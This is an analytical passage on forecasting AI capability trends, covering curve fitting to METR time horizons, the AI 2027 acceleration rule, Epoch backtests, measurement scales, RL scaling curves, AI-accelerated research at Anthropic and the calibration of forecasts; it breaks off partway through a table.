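Some forecasters think growth is faster than exponential. If the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to h, the result is an exponential. If it grows in proportion to h², the result is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, t1. The general form is:

h = A/(t1 − date)^q

Soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, a comparison on an online forum mistakenly found that a hyperbola with q = 2 fitted METR's data much better than an exponential. Its author had fitted the hyperbola to the raw time horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the raw values. This gave a total squared error of 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. When a second analyst fitted both to the raw values, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The hyperbola also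 did worse when both were fitted to logarithms. The first author accepted the correction.

The same mistake weakens Ge and colleagues' comparison, although the curve favored there bends the other way. The second analyst also tried a double exponential, which predicts much faster growth than the exponential but was almost indistinguishable from it on past data. An S-shaped curve, which predicts much slower growth, had a lower error than either.

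Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian analysis of the individual task results. Four trajectories for ability over time (a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and one that levels off) fitted the data equally well. The 95% interval for when AI could do tasks that would take a person 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line, and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic. Each interval is more than two years wide and holds only if its trajectory is the right one.

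The best-known faster-than-exponential curve is in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In one branch of that model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table compares this rule with a steady exponential, with the first doubling taking four months in both.

| Months from now | Growth with steady doubling | Growth with each doubling 10% shorter |
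|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 12 | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 36 | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold |
| 40 | 1,024-fold | infinite |

After a year the curves differ by a factor of 1.3, well within the error bars for a single system. Two years later they differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

Critics objected in 2025 that the rule largely determines the forecast in advance. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The projected time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at a minute or a day. The choice of 10% matters more than the starting point, since using 5% would delay this to 80 months. Extended backward from o3, the 10% rule also implies that the rise from GPT-2's two-second horizon took about eight years, when it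 took six.

An infinite time horizon would mean that an AI system succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, which is less absurd than it sounds. Defenders of the curve argue that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year project, so later doublings should come more easily. Cotra's point about dividing long projects into shorter tasks supports this. These arguments support some acceleration, but they don't determine how much or when it should start.

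Early results were below the *AI 2027* line. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, and a commenter there noted that the line reached four hours at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 70 minutes. The comparison is uncertain because Moss contends that METR's 80% time horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The results count against the line as drawn, but a curve that accelerates later or more gently could still be right. The faster growth of 2026 fits such a curve, but it also fits a single switch to a shorter, constant doubling time.

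### Testing curves on later data

A fairer comparison withholds the later data when fitting each curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves and four measures of capability: Epoch's capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

The slowest-growing candidate curve was a single straight line. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and a third allowed one bend. The remaining five all accelerated, ranging from a slight upward curve to a hyperbola. Because METR's time horizons were on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means exponential growth, and the exponential candidate means double-exponential growth.

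Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest systems, predicted all the later ones, then added one observation and repeated. It recorded errors for the next release and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose in advance to use the six-month error as the main test. It also checked whether dropping single observations, or blocks of 10% of the data, would change which curve predicted best.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On these three, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models had made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test could not establish a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, the single line predicted best. Epoch suggests this may be partly because WeirdML gives an AI model only five attempts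 and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

Scoring curves by their predictions is better than scoring them by their fit, because an extra constant then helps only if it improves predictions. This method supports the claim that METR's long-run trend line was too slow by early 2026. It is doubtful whether it can support much stronger claims about a curve.

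The tests on METR's data run from January 2024 to the report's publication in April 2026. Those 27 months contain four separate six-month periods and only two separate years, so the many overlapping tests reuse the same few stretches of history. The tests also looked no more than 12 months ahead, and at that distance the *AI 2027* rule and a steady exponential still nearly agree. If a curve predicts best at six months, that is some reason to trust it for the next six months, perhaps for a year, but almost no evidence of how accurate it will be for 2030.

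The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because it fits a separate line to reasoning models, which did not exist before September 2024. A forecaster using the same method in early 2024 would have chosen between a single line and a smooth curve, and the break would have surprised them. None of the eight candidates levels off, although the line with one bend could turn downward. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about whether progress will plateau, though it is good evidence about whether progress sped up.

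Anthropic's AI models present the same ambiguity between a jump and a faster slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined these models, including unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with other trend lines and showed that the points also fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR argues against a jump alone, but outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The difference is large for a forecast, because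 a steeper slope adds to capabilities every year rather than just once.

### The vertical scale

All these disputes rest on the assumption that the vertical axis measures progress in equal steps. Epoch's capabilities index rises in a roughly straight line, while METR's time horizons curve sharply upward, even though the two measures cover largely the same AI systems. In Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, one additional unit on the index multiplies the time horizon by about 40. Linear growth of one unit a year on the index therefore corresponds to about 40-fold annual growth in time horizons.

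Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that forecasters can't tell from the data whether AI progress is linear, exponential or accelerating. That would require an interval scale, on which each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores show at most which AI system is better, and give little indication of how much better.

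The capabilities index may not solve this problem, because its distances depend on an assumed logistic curve. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem for the overall shape of the trend. A more serious problem is that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the AI systems that exist at the time. If progress slows but each new benchmark also covers a narrower range of difficulty, progress could still look steady. The index can correct for this only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Lewis therefore suspects that the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch's index and METR's time horizons could be a shared measurement artifact. If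 so, two of Epoch's three positive results don't confirm each other.

Time horizons are measured in units of time, but equal differences in time don't represent equal differences in capability. If they did, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would be larger than everything earlier AI research had achieved, which few people would accept. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that accuracy on HCAST, one of METR's task collections, is enough to predict the exponential trend. Because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, a steady rise in the share solved produces exponential growth in the time horizon, so the two trends describe the same results.

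One reply is that this happens only with some benchmarks. The time humans need to complete the tasks must span many orders of magnitude, and many benchmarks cover a much narrower range. That time must also predict which tasks AI systems fail, which has to be tested.

In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI system's ability directly from the tasks it solved, as well as its time horizon. Once rescaled to METR's units, the ability estimates agreed almost perfectly with the time horizons, with an R² of 0.996 on the logarithmic scale. The straight line in METR's plot therefore fits ability on a logistic scale as well as it fits the logarithm of task length. This is some evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the timing of a few tasks, but it doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because the logistic scale is one of the assumptions in dispute.

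A more practical reason to prefer one scale to another is that it predicts better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes nine months later. A straight line through these two points in minutes reaches 40 hours in November 2031. A straight line through their logarithms reaches it in October 2026, close to when METR reported time horizons of about that length. Two points are too few for a good forecast, and the logarithmic one may have been lucky, but the linear forecast's error of five years is a good reason not to extrapolate on a linear scale.

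Choosing a scale and choosing a functional form are the same decision. Any steadily rising curve becomes a straight line on a suitably stretched vertical axis. Calling a trend "linear on the right scale" therefore adds no evidence that it will continue.

The scale that best fits past data may also stop working, because Nguyen and Fithian's curve of difficulty against task length could bend again beyond 30 hours. If each doubling of length adds only half as much difficulty beyond that point, AI systems that improve at a constant rate will double their time horizons twice as fast. Forecasters would see an acceleration even though the pace of AI research had not changed. If difficulty rises more steeply instead, the same steady improvement will look like the start of a plateau.

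### Forecasts that do not depend on the scale

If a forecast specifies a test and a date, its truth doesn't depend on the scale used to plot progress. "By the end of 2027, an AI system will complete half of these month-long tasks" is equally true or false whether the axis shows hours, logarithms or index points. The same is true of a forecast that one developer will match another's current results within eight months, or that no system will beat today's best score for two years. Even a hyperbolic trend implies a forecast of this kind, that AI systems will pass every finite task length before t1, the date at which the curve goes to infinity.

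Forecasts that capability will double, grow exponentially or speed up depend on the scale used to measure it, so a forecaster should state which one. For example, Epoch's finding of acceleration concerns the logarithm of the time horizon and two particular indexes, not capability in general.

A forecast stated this way can be checked, but its date still comes from a curve that was straight on some scale, and changing the scale changes the date. The named test also has to resemble the work the reader cares about. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates on METR's scale with time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If that gap stayed constant, OpenAI's internal time horizon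 would reach a given length 18 months after the METR-based estimate with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and nearly three years after it with a doubling time of seven months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

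## Forecasts for AI systems trained in new ways

Past AI systems vary in compute and release date, so a forecaster can see how results have changed with them. There is no comparable data for a new training method, because no past system used it.

### A predictor that never varied

Suppose that in mid-2024 a forecaster has benchmark scores for three language models and wants to predict the score of a fourth. The fourth model's developer will also train it to work through problems in writing before answering. In the table, 1 means a model has this reasoning training and 0 means it doesn't.

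| AI model | log10 compute | Reasoning training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 0 | 10% |
| B | 24 | 0 | 20% |
| C | 25 | 0 | 30% |
| Target | 24.5 | 1 | ? |

The target is inside the convex hull only if some weighted average of A, B and C matches it on both compute and reasoning training. All three have a 0 for reasoning training, so any weighted average of them does too, but the target has a 1. Any AI model with reasoning training is therefore outside the hull, whatever its compute.

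Gower distance cannot be calculated here because it divides each difference by the predictor's range, and the range of reasoning training is zero. A program that skipped such predictors would use compute alone and put the target only 0.25 away from B and C.

Regression can't estimate the effect of reasoning training from A, B and C either, because none of them had it. An equation with a term for that training fits all three equally well whether the training adds 40 points, adds nothing or subtracts 10. The data therefore don't limit the forecast's model dependence, which is how much the forecast changes with the choice of equation.

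If the forecaster leaves out reasoning training, the warning disappears, because the target's compute is halfway between B's and C's, which puts the target inside the hull. A straight line then predicts a score of 25%. This forecast is sensible for another model like B and C, but nothing in the data supports it for a model with reasoning training.

Suppose the new model, D, scores 50%. The next target also has reasoning training, with a log10 compute of 25.5, where the old line gives 35%. If reasoning training adds 25 points at every scale, the forecast is 60%. If it doubles the score at every scale, the forecast is 70%. Both rules fit all four models exactly. A second reasoning model at a different scale could help choose between the two forecasts, but a hundred more models without reasoning training would only make the 35% estimate more precise.

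The hull test leads to the same conclusion. A weighted average of the observed models can have a 1 for reasoning training only if all its weight is on models that have a 1, and D is the only one. Gower distance works again once D is in the data, but it can understate how much a new method matters. A difference in reasoning training adds 0.5 to the distance when there are two predictors but only 0.1 when there are ten, because every predictor counts equally however much it affects the score.

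The models in any data set share many features. They may all be transformers, for example, and may have learned mainly from text that people wrote. A forecaster who made every shared feature a predictor would find almost every target outside the hull, since each new system is new in some respect. Somebody has to judge which of these features matter, because the data contain no models that differ in them and so can't show their effects.

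### What a scaling law holds fixed

Some of these features are well known. Bryant and Liu point out that a fitted scaling law holds for one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one set of choices such as the optimizer, learning rate schedule and batch size, because the fitted constants depend on all of these. Before refitting laws to five published sets of language model runs, they cut each set down to runs with a single training recipe.

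Taken strictly, this would rule out most forecasts, since developers change something in the recipe with nearly every model. But some changes matter much more than others. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied which ones disturb the link between a language model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For a fixed recipe, they describe this link with a shifted power law:

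test loss = K × (text loss − E1)^κ + E2

E1 and E2 are the lowest losses that models trained with this recipe can reach on the text and on the questions, and K and κ are constants to fit.

The researchers trained a transformer (Llama) and a model with a very different architecture (Mamba), each with about 420 million parameters, and added public models from other developers. They used over 6,000 saved versions of these models. They changed one part of the recipe at a time and checked whether the models still fell on the old curve.

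Changing the pretraining text, from which a model learns to predict the next token, moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from one collection moved it slightly. Replacing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had a minor effect, as did replacing Llama with Mamba. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect.

Two AI models with the same pretraining data and the same text loss should have about the same test loss, even if their architectures differ. When a developer changes the architecture, a forecaster can therefore keep the old relationship between text loss and test loss and needs only a new forecast of text loss. The forecaster has to measure that relationship again if the pretraining data change.

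Skipping that step can cause large forecast errors. The four-option benchmark discussed earlier has a ceiling of 100%, a k of 10 and a halfway point at a loss of 2.2. If a new data mixture lowers the test loss from 2.2 to 2.1 while the text loss stays the same, the score rises from 62.5% to about 80%. A forecaster could predict the text loss perfectly and still be wrong about the score by about 17 points.

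Lourie and colleagues rely on this result in their small-scale experiments and call it the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). They restrict their method to research that changes the model while holding the data fixed, and expect research on data to need other techniques. They say that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers, not accuracy. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, although its test loss followed the curve well.

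The correspondence between pretraining loss and capability also stops at the end of pretraining. Reasoning training starts from a finished language model, so the versions before and after it have the same pretraining loss, even though their capabilities can differ greatly.

### Curves for reinforcement learning

Reasoning training relies heavily on reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program rewards correct answers, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Developers have increased RL compute quickly, more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and researchers have begun to fit curves to it.

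The largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor. Their curve describes the pass rate R, the share of attempts that solve held-out problems:

R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, R0 is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues note that the formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data.

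For a model with 8 billion parameters, researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. In both cases, the later measurements followed the curve closely.

These tests extrapolate by factors of only 2 and 2.8, compared with about 190 for the Chinchilla forecast. They also continue a single training run, so the recipe, the starting model and the source of problems are the same before and after the cutoff. The pass rate also changes little near its ceiling. For example, on a curve with a B of 1 that reaches half its total gain at 5,000 GPU-hours, a run reaches 91% of that gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 95% by 100,000, so a forecast of no change between those two points would also have been nearly right.

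The constants fitted in these experiments also carry over poorly between recipes. When Khatri and colleagues raised the numerical precision of the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecaster with a perfect fit to the old version would have concluded that no amount of compute could raise performance above 0.52. Few forecasters would think to include the precision of one layer as a predictor. The batch size and the formula that turns rewards into updates can also move the ceiling, while other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly change how fast a run approaches it. Some recipes that led at small scale fell behind at larger scale. The extrapolations were reliable for stable recipes, but some of the alternatives became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

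The S-shape itself has held up better, and it also fit runs with a larger model, longer answers, and joint training on mathematics and code. A later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. It therefore seems reasonable for a developer with a new recipe to start from the S-shape, as long as they run the recipe long enough to estimate the curve's constants again.

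A model's improvement in the subject it is trained on is a poor guide to its results in other subjects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Curves fitted to the earlier part of training predicted mathematics scores well at up to twice the compute, but predicted coding and planning scores less reliably.

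The choice of metric can also reverse the result. After RL, models usually solved more problems than before on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. One exception was BoxNet, a task the Qwen model had rarely solved before RL. Its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues think this happens because RL changes how often a model chooses each of its strategies. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions and found that the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On this account, performance on a new task gets worse if the task needs a strategy that mathematics training made rarer. A forecaster would therefore have to know which strategies a task requires, and neither RL compute nor the mathematics score contains that information.

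### When AI speeds up AI research

A trend over time can also break because the research process changes. People did most of the work behind past progress, so the data contain little variation in how much AI speeds up AI research. The table of models A, B and C has nearly the same problem. If AI now does a large share of the work, a trend fitted to earlier years omits this speedup as a predictor.

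METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside attempt to measure how much faster the company is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks on internal data about benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the pace was about twice what it had been, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but only for well-specified tasks. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index.

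| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval excludes 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. Here too, the choice of analysis adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

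Unreleased internal models strengthen the case. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump at Mythos could explain the public models' scores, but that the internal models undermine this explanation. Including them also raises the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 earlier. But dprkay observes that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and infers that they are different versions of the same pretrained model. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

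The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the reasoning about the cause. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

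### From a speedup to a date

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used it in new forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

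They first estimate that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One simple way to get this figure is to multiply the logarithm of the total speedup by METR's 80%. A total speedup of 2 then gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 for a total speedup of 1.3 and 2.4 for a total speedup of 3, before allowing for any doubt about the 80%.

They then use several methods to get a date. The table shows five of them.

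| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation, keeping only runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Linear trend in AI systems' research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in R&D speedup per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its R&D Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

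The five methods give dates that span well over a year, which is not much for forecasts of this kind. But several of them use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

In August, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the simulation gave a probability of under 4% to a speedup of at least 1.7 in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This is a valid way to update a forecast if the simulation and the estimate are both right, but when an observation is this surprising, one of them may well be wrong.

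Suppose METR would report a doubling in 80% of cases where AI's true contribution is at least 1.7, and in 10% of cases where it is smaller. Such a report would then raise the probability that the contribution is at least 1.7 from 4% to only 25%. A forecaster who finds 25% too low has to distrust the simulation, and so has less reason to believe the dates it produces. Lifland and colleagues investigate why their simulation was wrong but reach no strong conclusion.

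The date also depends on how the speedup grows from here. In one variant, Lifland and colleagues require the simulation to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November, which gives a later date. Many curves fit these two points, and the table uses three simple rules to extend them.

| Rule for each six months | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup rises by 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
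| Speedup grows by the same factor | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Part of the speedup above 1 grows by the same factor | 3.5 | 9.6 |

A related argument concerns how much faster researchers themselves must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI doubles overall progress, it must speed up researchers much more than that. Progress also depends on training compute, so doubling it through software alone would take software improvements that arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Software improvements in turn need both researchers' work and compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two count equally:

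software progress = work^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, work has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of 2 to 3. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast, an exponent of 0.5 implies that work is 6.3 times as fast, while 0.4 implies 9.9 and 0.6 implies 4.6. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12, which fits an estimate of 10. Other evidence suggests a smaller speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding used to take half of a researcher's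 time and the same kind of formula applies, eight times as much code makes the researcher 2.8 times as productive.

The path from METR's data to a date in 2027 therefore has links of very different strength:

| Link | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index has risen faster since October 2025 | Benchmark scores |
| It has risen about twice as fast | Benchmark scores, but estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 |
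| AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration | METR's judgment, with most of the key evidence redacted |
| Benchmark gains mean similar gains in research ability | Assumption; METR calls the link to broader ability uncertain |
| No bottleneck will stop the speedup from growing | METR observed none, but its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted |
| The speedup will grow along a particular curve | Assumption |

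The measured links are good evidence that something changed at Anthropic within the past year. They are much less informative about when AI will replace human researchers, because that requires all six links and there is no data yet on the last one.

### Trends that already include new methods

A new method does not necessarily invalidate a trend. Between GPT-2 and o3, developers introduced training on human feedback, the use of software tools and reasoning training, and METR's straight line still fits the whole period closely. Because the trend already includes the effects of these methods, extending it assumes only that new ones will keep arriving about as often as before and help about as much.

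This is a good argument for trends over time, but it doesn't apply to a scaling law fitted to runs that all used the same training recipe, because those runs don't show what happens when the method changes.

Even trends over time include few training methods, so a line fitted to dozens of AI systems can have narrow error bars although only a handful of methods produced those systems. Suppose four major new methods appeared at random times in the seven years from 2019 to 2026. The 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about one to ten per seven years. Even if the rate were known to be exactly four per seven years, there would be a 32% chance of no major new methods in a given two-year period.

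Epoch's separate line for reasoning models suggests that new methods have also changed the pace of progress, but part of that change may be temporary. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. RL compute can therefore grow about 27-fold before it matches pretraining, which is fewer than two increases as large as the one from o1 to o3. After that, it can't keep growing much faster than the total budget. A trend fitted to the period when RL compute was catching up includes a boost that developers can't repeat. Progress sped up further in 2026, so either this limit had not yet taken effect or other gains outweighed it.

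The automation of AI research is a more serious problem for the argument. Unlike earlier methods, which changed the AI systems themselves, automation changes how fast new methods arrive, and extrapolating the trend requires that rate to be steady. A deliberate slowdown could offset this effect. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. No past trend includes automated AI research or a deliberate slowdown on a large scale.

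This matters more for longer forecasts. If Anthropic's pace stays between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, the next six months will bring 8 to 18 months of progress at the old pace, and the next three years will bring 4 to 9 years of it. The three-year range assumes that the speedup stops growing.

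## Comparing error bars with what happened

If a forecaster's 80% intervals are accurate, about eight outcomes in ten fall inside them. The share that falls inside is called coverage, and a backtest measures it on past data. The forecaster picks a past date, fits the curve to the data available then, forecasts outcomes for several later dates, and checks which ones fell inside the intervals. Then they move the starting date forward and repeat.

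Backtesting a forecast using only what people knew at the time is difficult because published measurements change. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted time horizons, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. A backtest that uses today's values for earlier systems gives the forecaster information that nobody had then. Using dated copies of the data prevents this, but the forecaster can still choose the curve with hindsight.

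### A backtest on ten observations

Suppose a forecaster has ten half-yearly measurements of the longest time horizon, written as doublings since the first: 0, 1.0, 2.2, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 6.5, 8.1, 9.5 and 11.0. Growth is about one doubling per half-year up to the sixth measurement and about one and a half after it.

The forecaster starts from the latest value and extends the average growth since the first value. The stated 80% interval is 0.6 doublings either way at one step, and it widens with the square root of the number of steps. After the fifth observation, growth has averaged 1.0 per step, so the four-step forecast is 4.0 + 4 × 1.0 = 8.0. The outcome was 9.5, so the error was 1.5. The table shows all the errors, in doublings.

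| Observations used | One step ahead | Two steps ahead | Four steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.83 | – |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.59 | – |
| 9 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Interval, either way | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| Outcomes inside | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

A forecaster should report coverage separately for each distance, because overall coverage can look close to the target even when the intervals fail at one distance. Across all distances, eight of the eleven outcomes (73%) fell inside their 80% intervals, but both four-step outcomes fell outside theirs.

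A forecaster can't determine how wide the four-step interval should be from one-step errors alone, because the width depends on what caused those errors. In the next table, each cause produces a typical one-step error of 0.5 doublings.

| Cause | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in each measurement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random gains and setbacks that persist | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
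| A wrong growth rate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| A growth rate that keeps changing at random | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

In the last row, a change in the growth rate during the first step affects all four steps, a change during the second affects three, and so on. The typical error is therefore 0.5 × √(16 + 9 + 4 + 1), or about 2.7. The size of one-step errors isn't enough to distinguish the four causes, even though the widest correct four-step interval is more than five times as wide as the narrowest.

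The two four-step misses are also weaker evidence than they seem. The forecasts started one step apart, so they share three of their four steps, and both missed because of the same speedup. Accurate 80% intervals would miss both outcomes 4% of the time if the forecasts were independent, but 20% of the time if a single event decided both.

Using overlapping forecasts doesn't make up for a short history. Twelve steps of history allow nine overlapping four-step forecasts but only three that don't overlap. If errors come from random gains and setbacks that persist, the average error of all nine is no more precise than the average of the three. Even ten fully independent forecasts are a small sample, since accurate 80% intervals would contain six or fewer of the ten outcomes 12% of the time.

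### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon of any AI system at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The latest measurement at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster.

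Going from five hours to 15 in 13 months requires a doubling every 8.2 months, and going to 40 requires one every 4.3 months. At the doubling times METR estimated on its original tasks for systems since 2019, 2023 and 2024, five hours would grow to about 20, 26 and 62 hours, respectively, by the end of 2026. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours covered the two slower trends but not the fastest.

By 5 March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already felt "much too conservative". Cotra's new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

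Faisal puts the latest measurement, from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, at about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would be just over 50 hours on 31 December.

The outcome is at or slightly above Cotra's 80th percentile. The January median was too low, but a result that high should occur about one time in five, so it isn't strong evidence that the range was too narrow. The March guess currently looks worse. Compared with an outcome of 40 hours, the January median is 0.7 doublings too low and a forecast of 100 hours is 1.3 doublings too high. Growing from 40 to 100 hours would take almost five months at the current pace.

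This score is provisional because the November figure uses new tasks, and METR says its published results are not a complete record of the most capable AI models. Errors in human completion times add further uncertainty. If the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error also applies to the new tasks, the true value could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, a wider range than Cotra gave in January.

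Other forecasts of time horizons were too high. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

### What panels and surveys expected

Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

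Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster AI progress than most members did. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did the same for their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and also gave results from a separate forecasting survey about 2025. The table combines figures from the two reviews.

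| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
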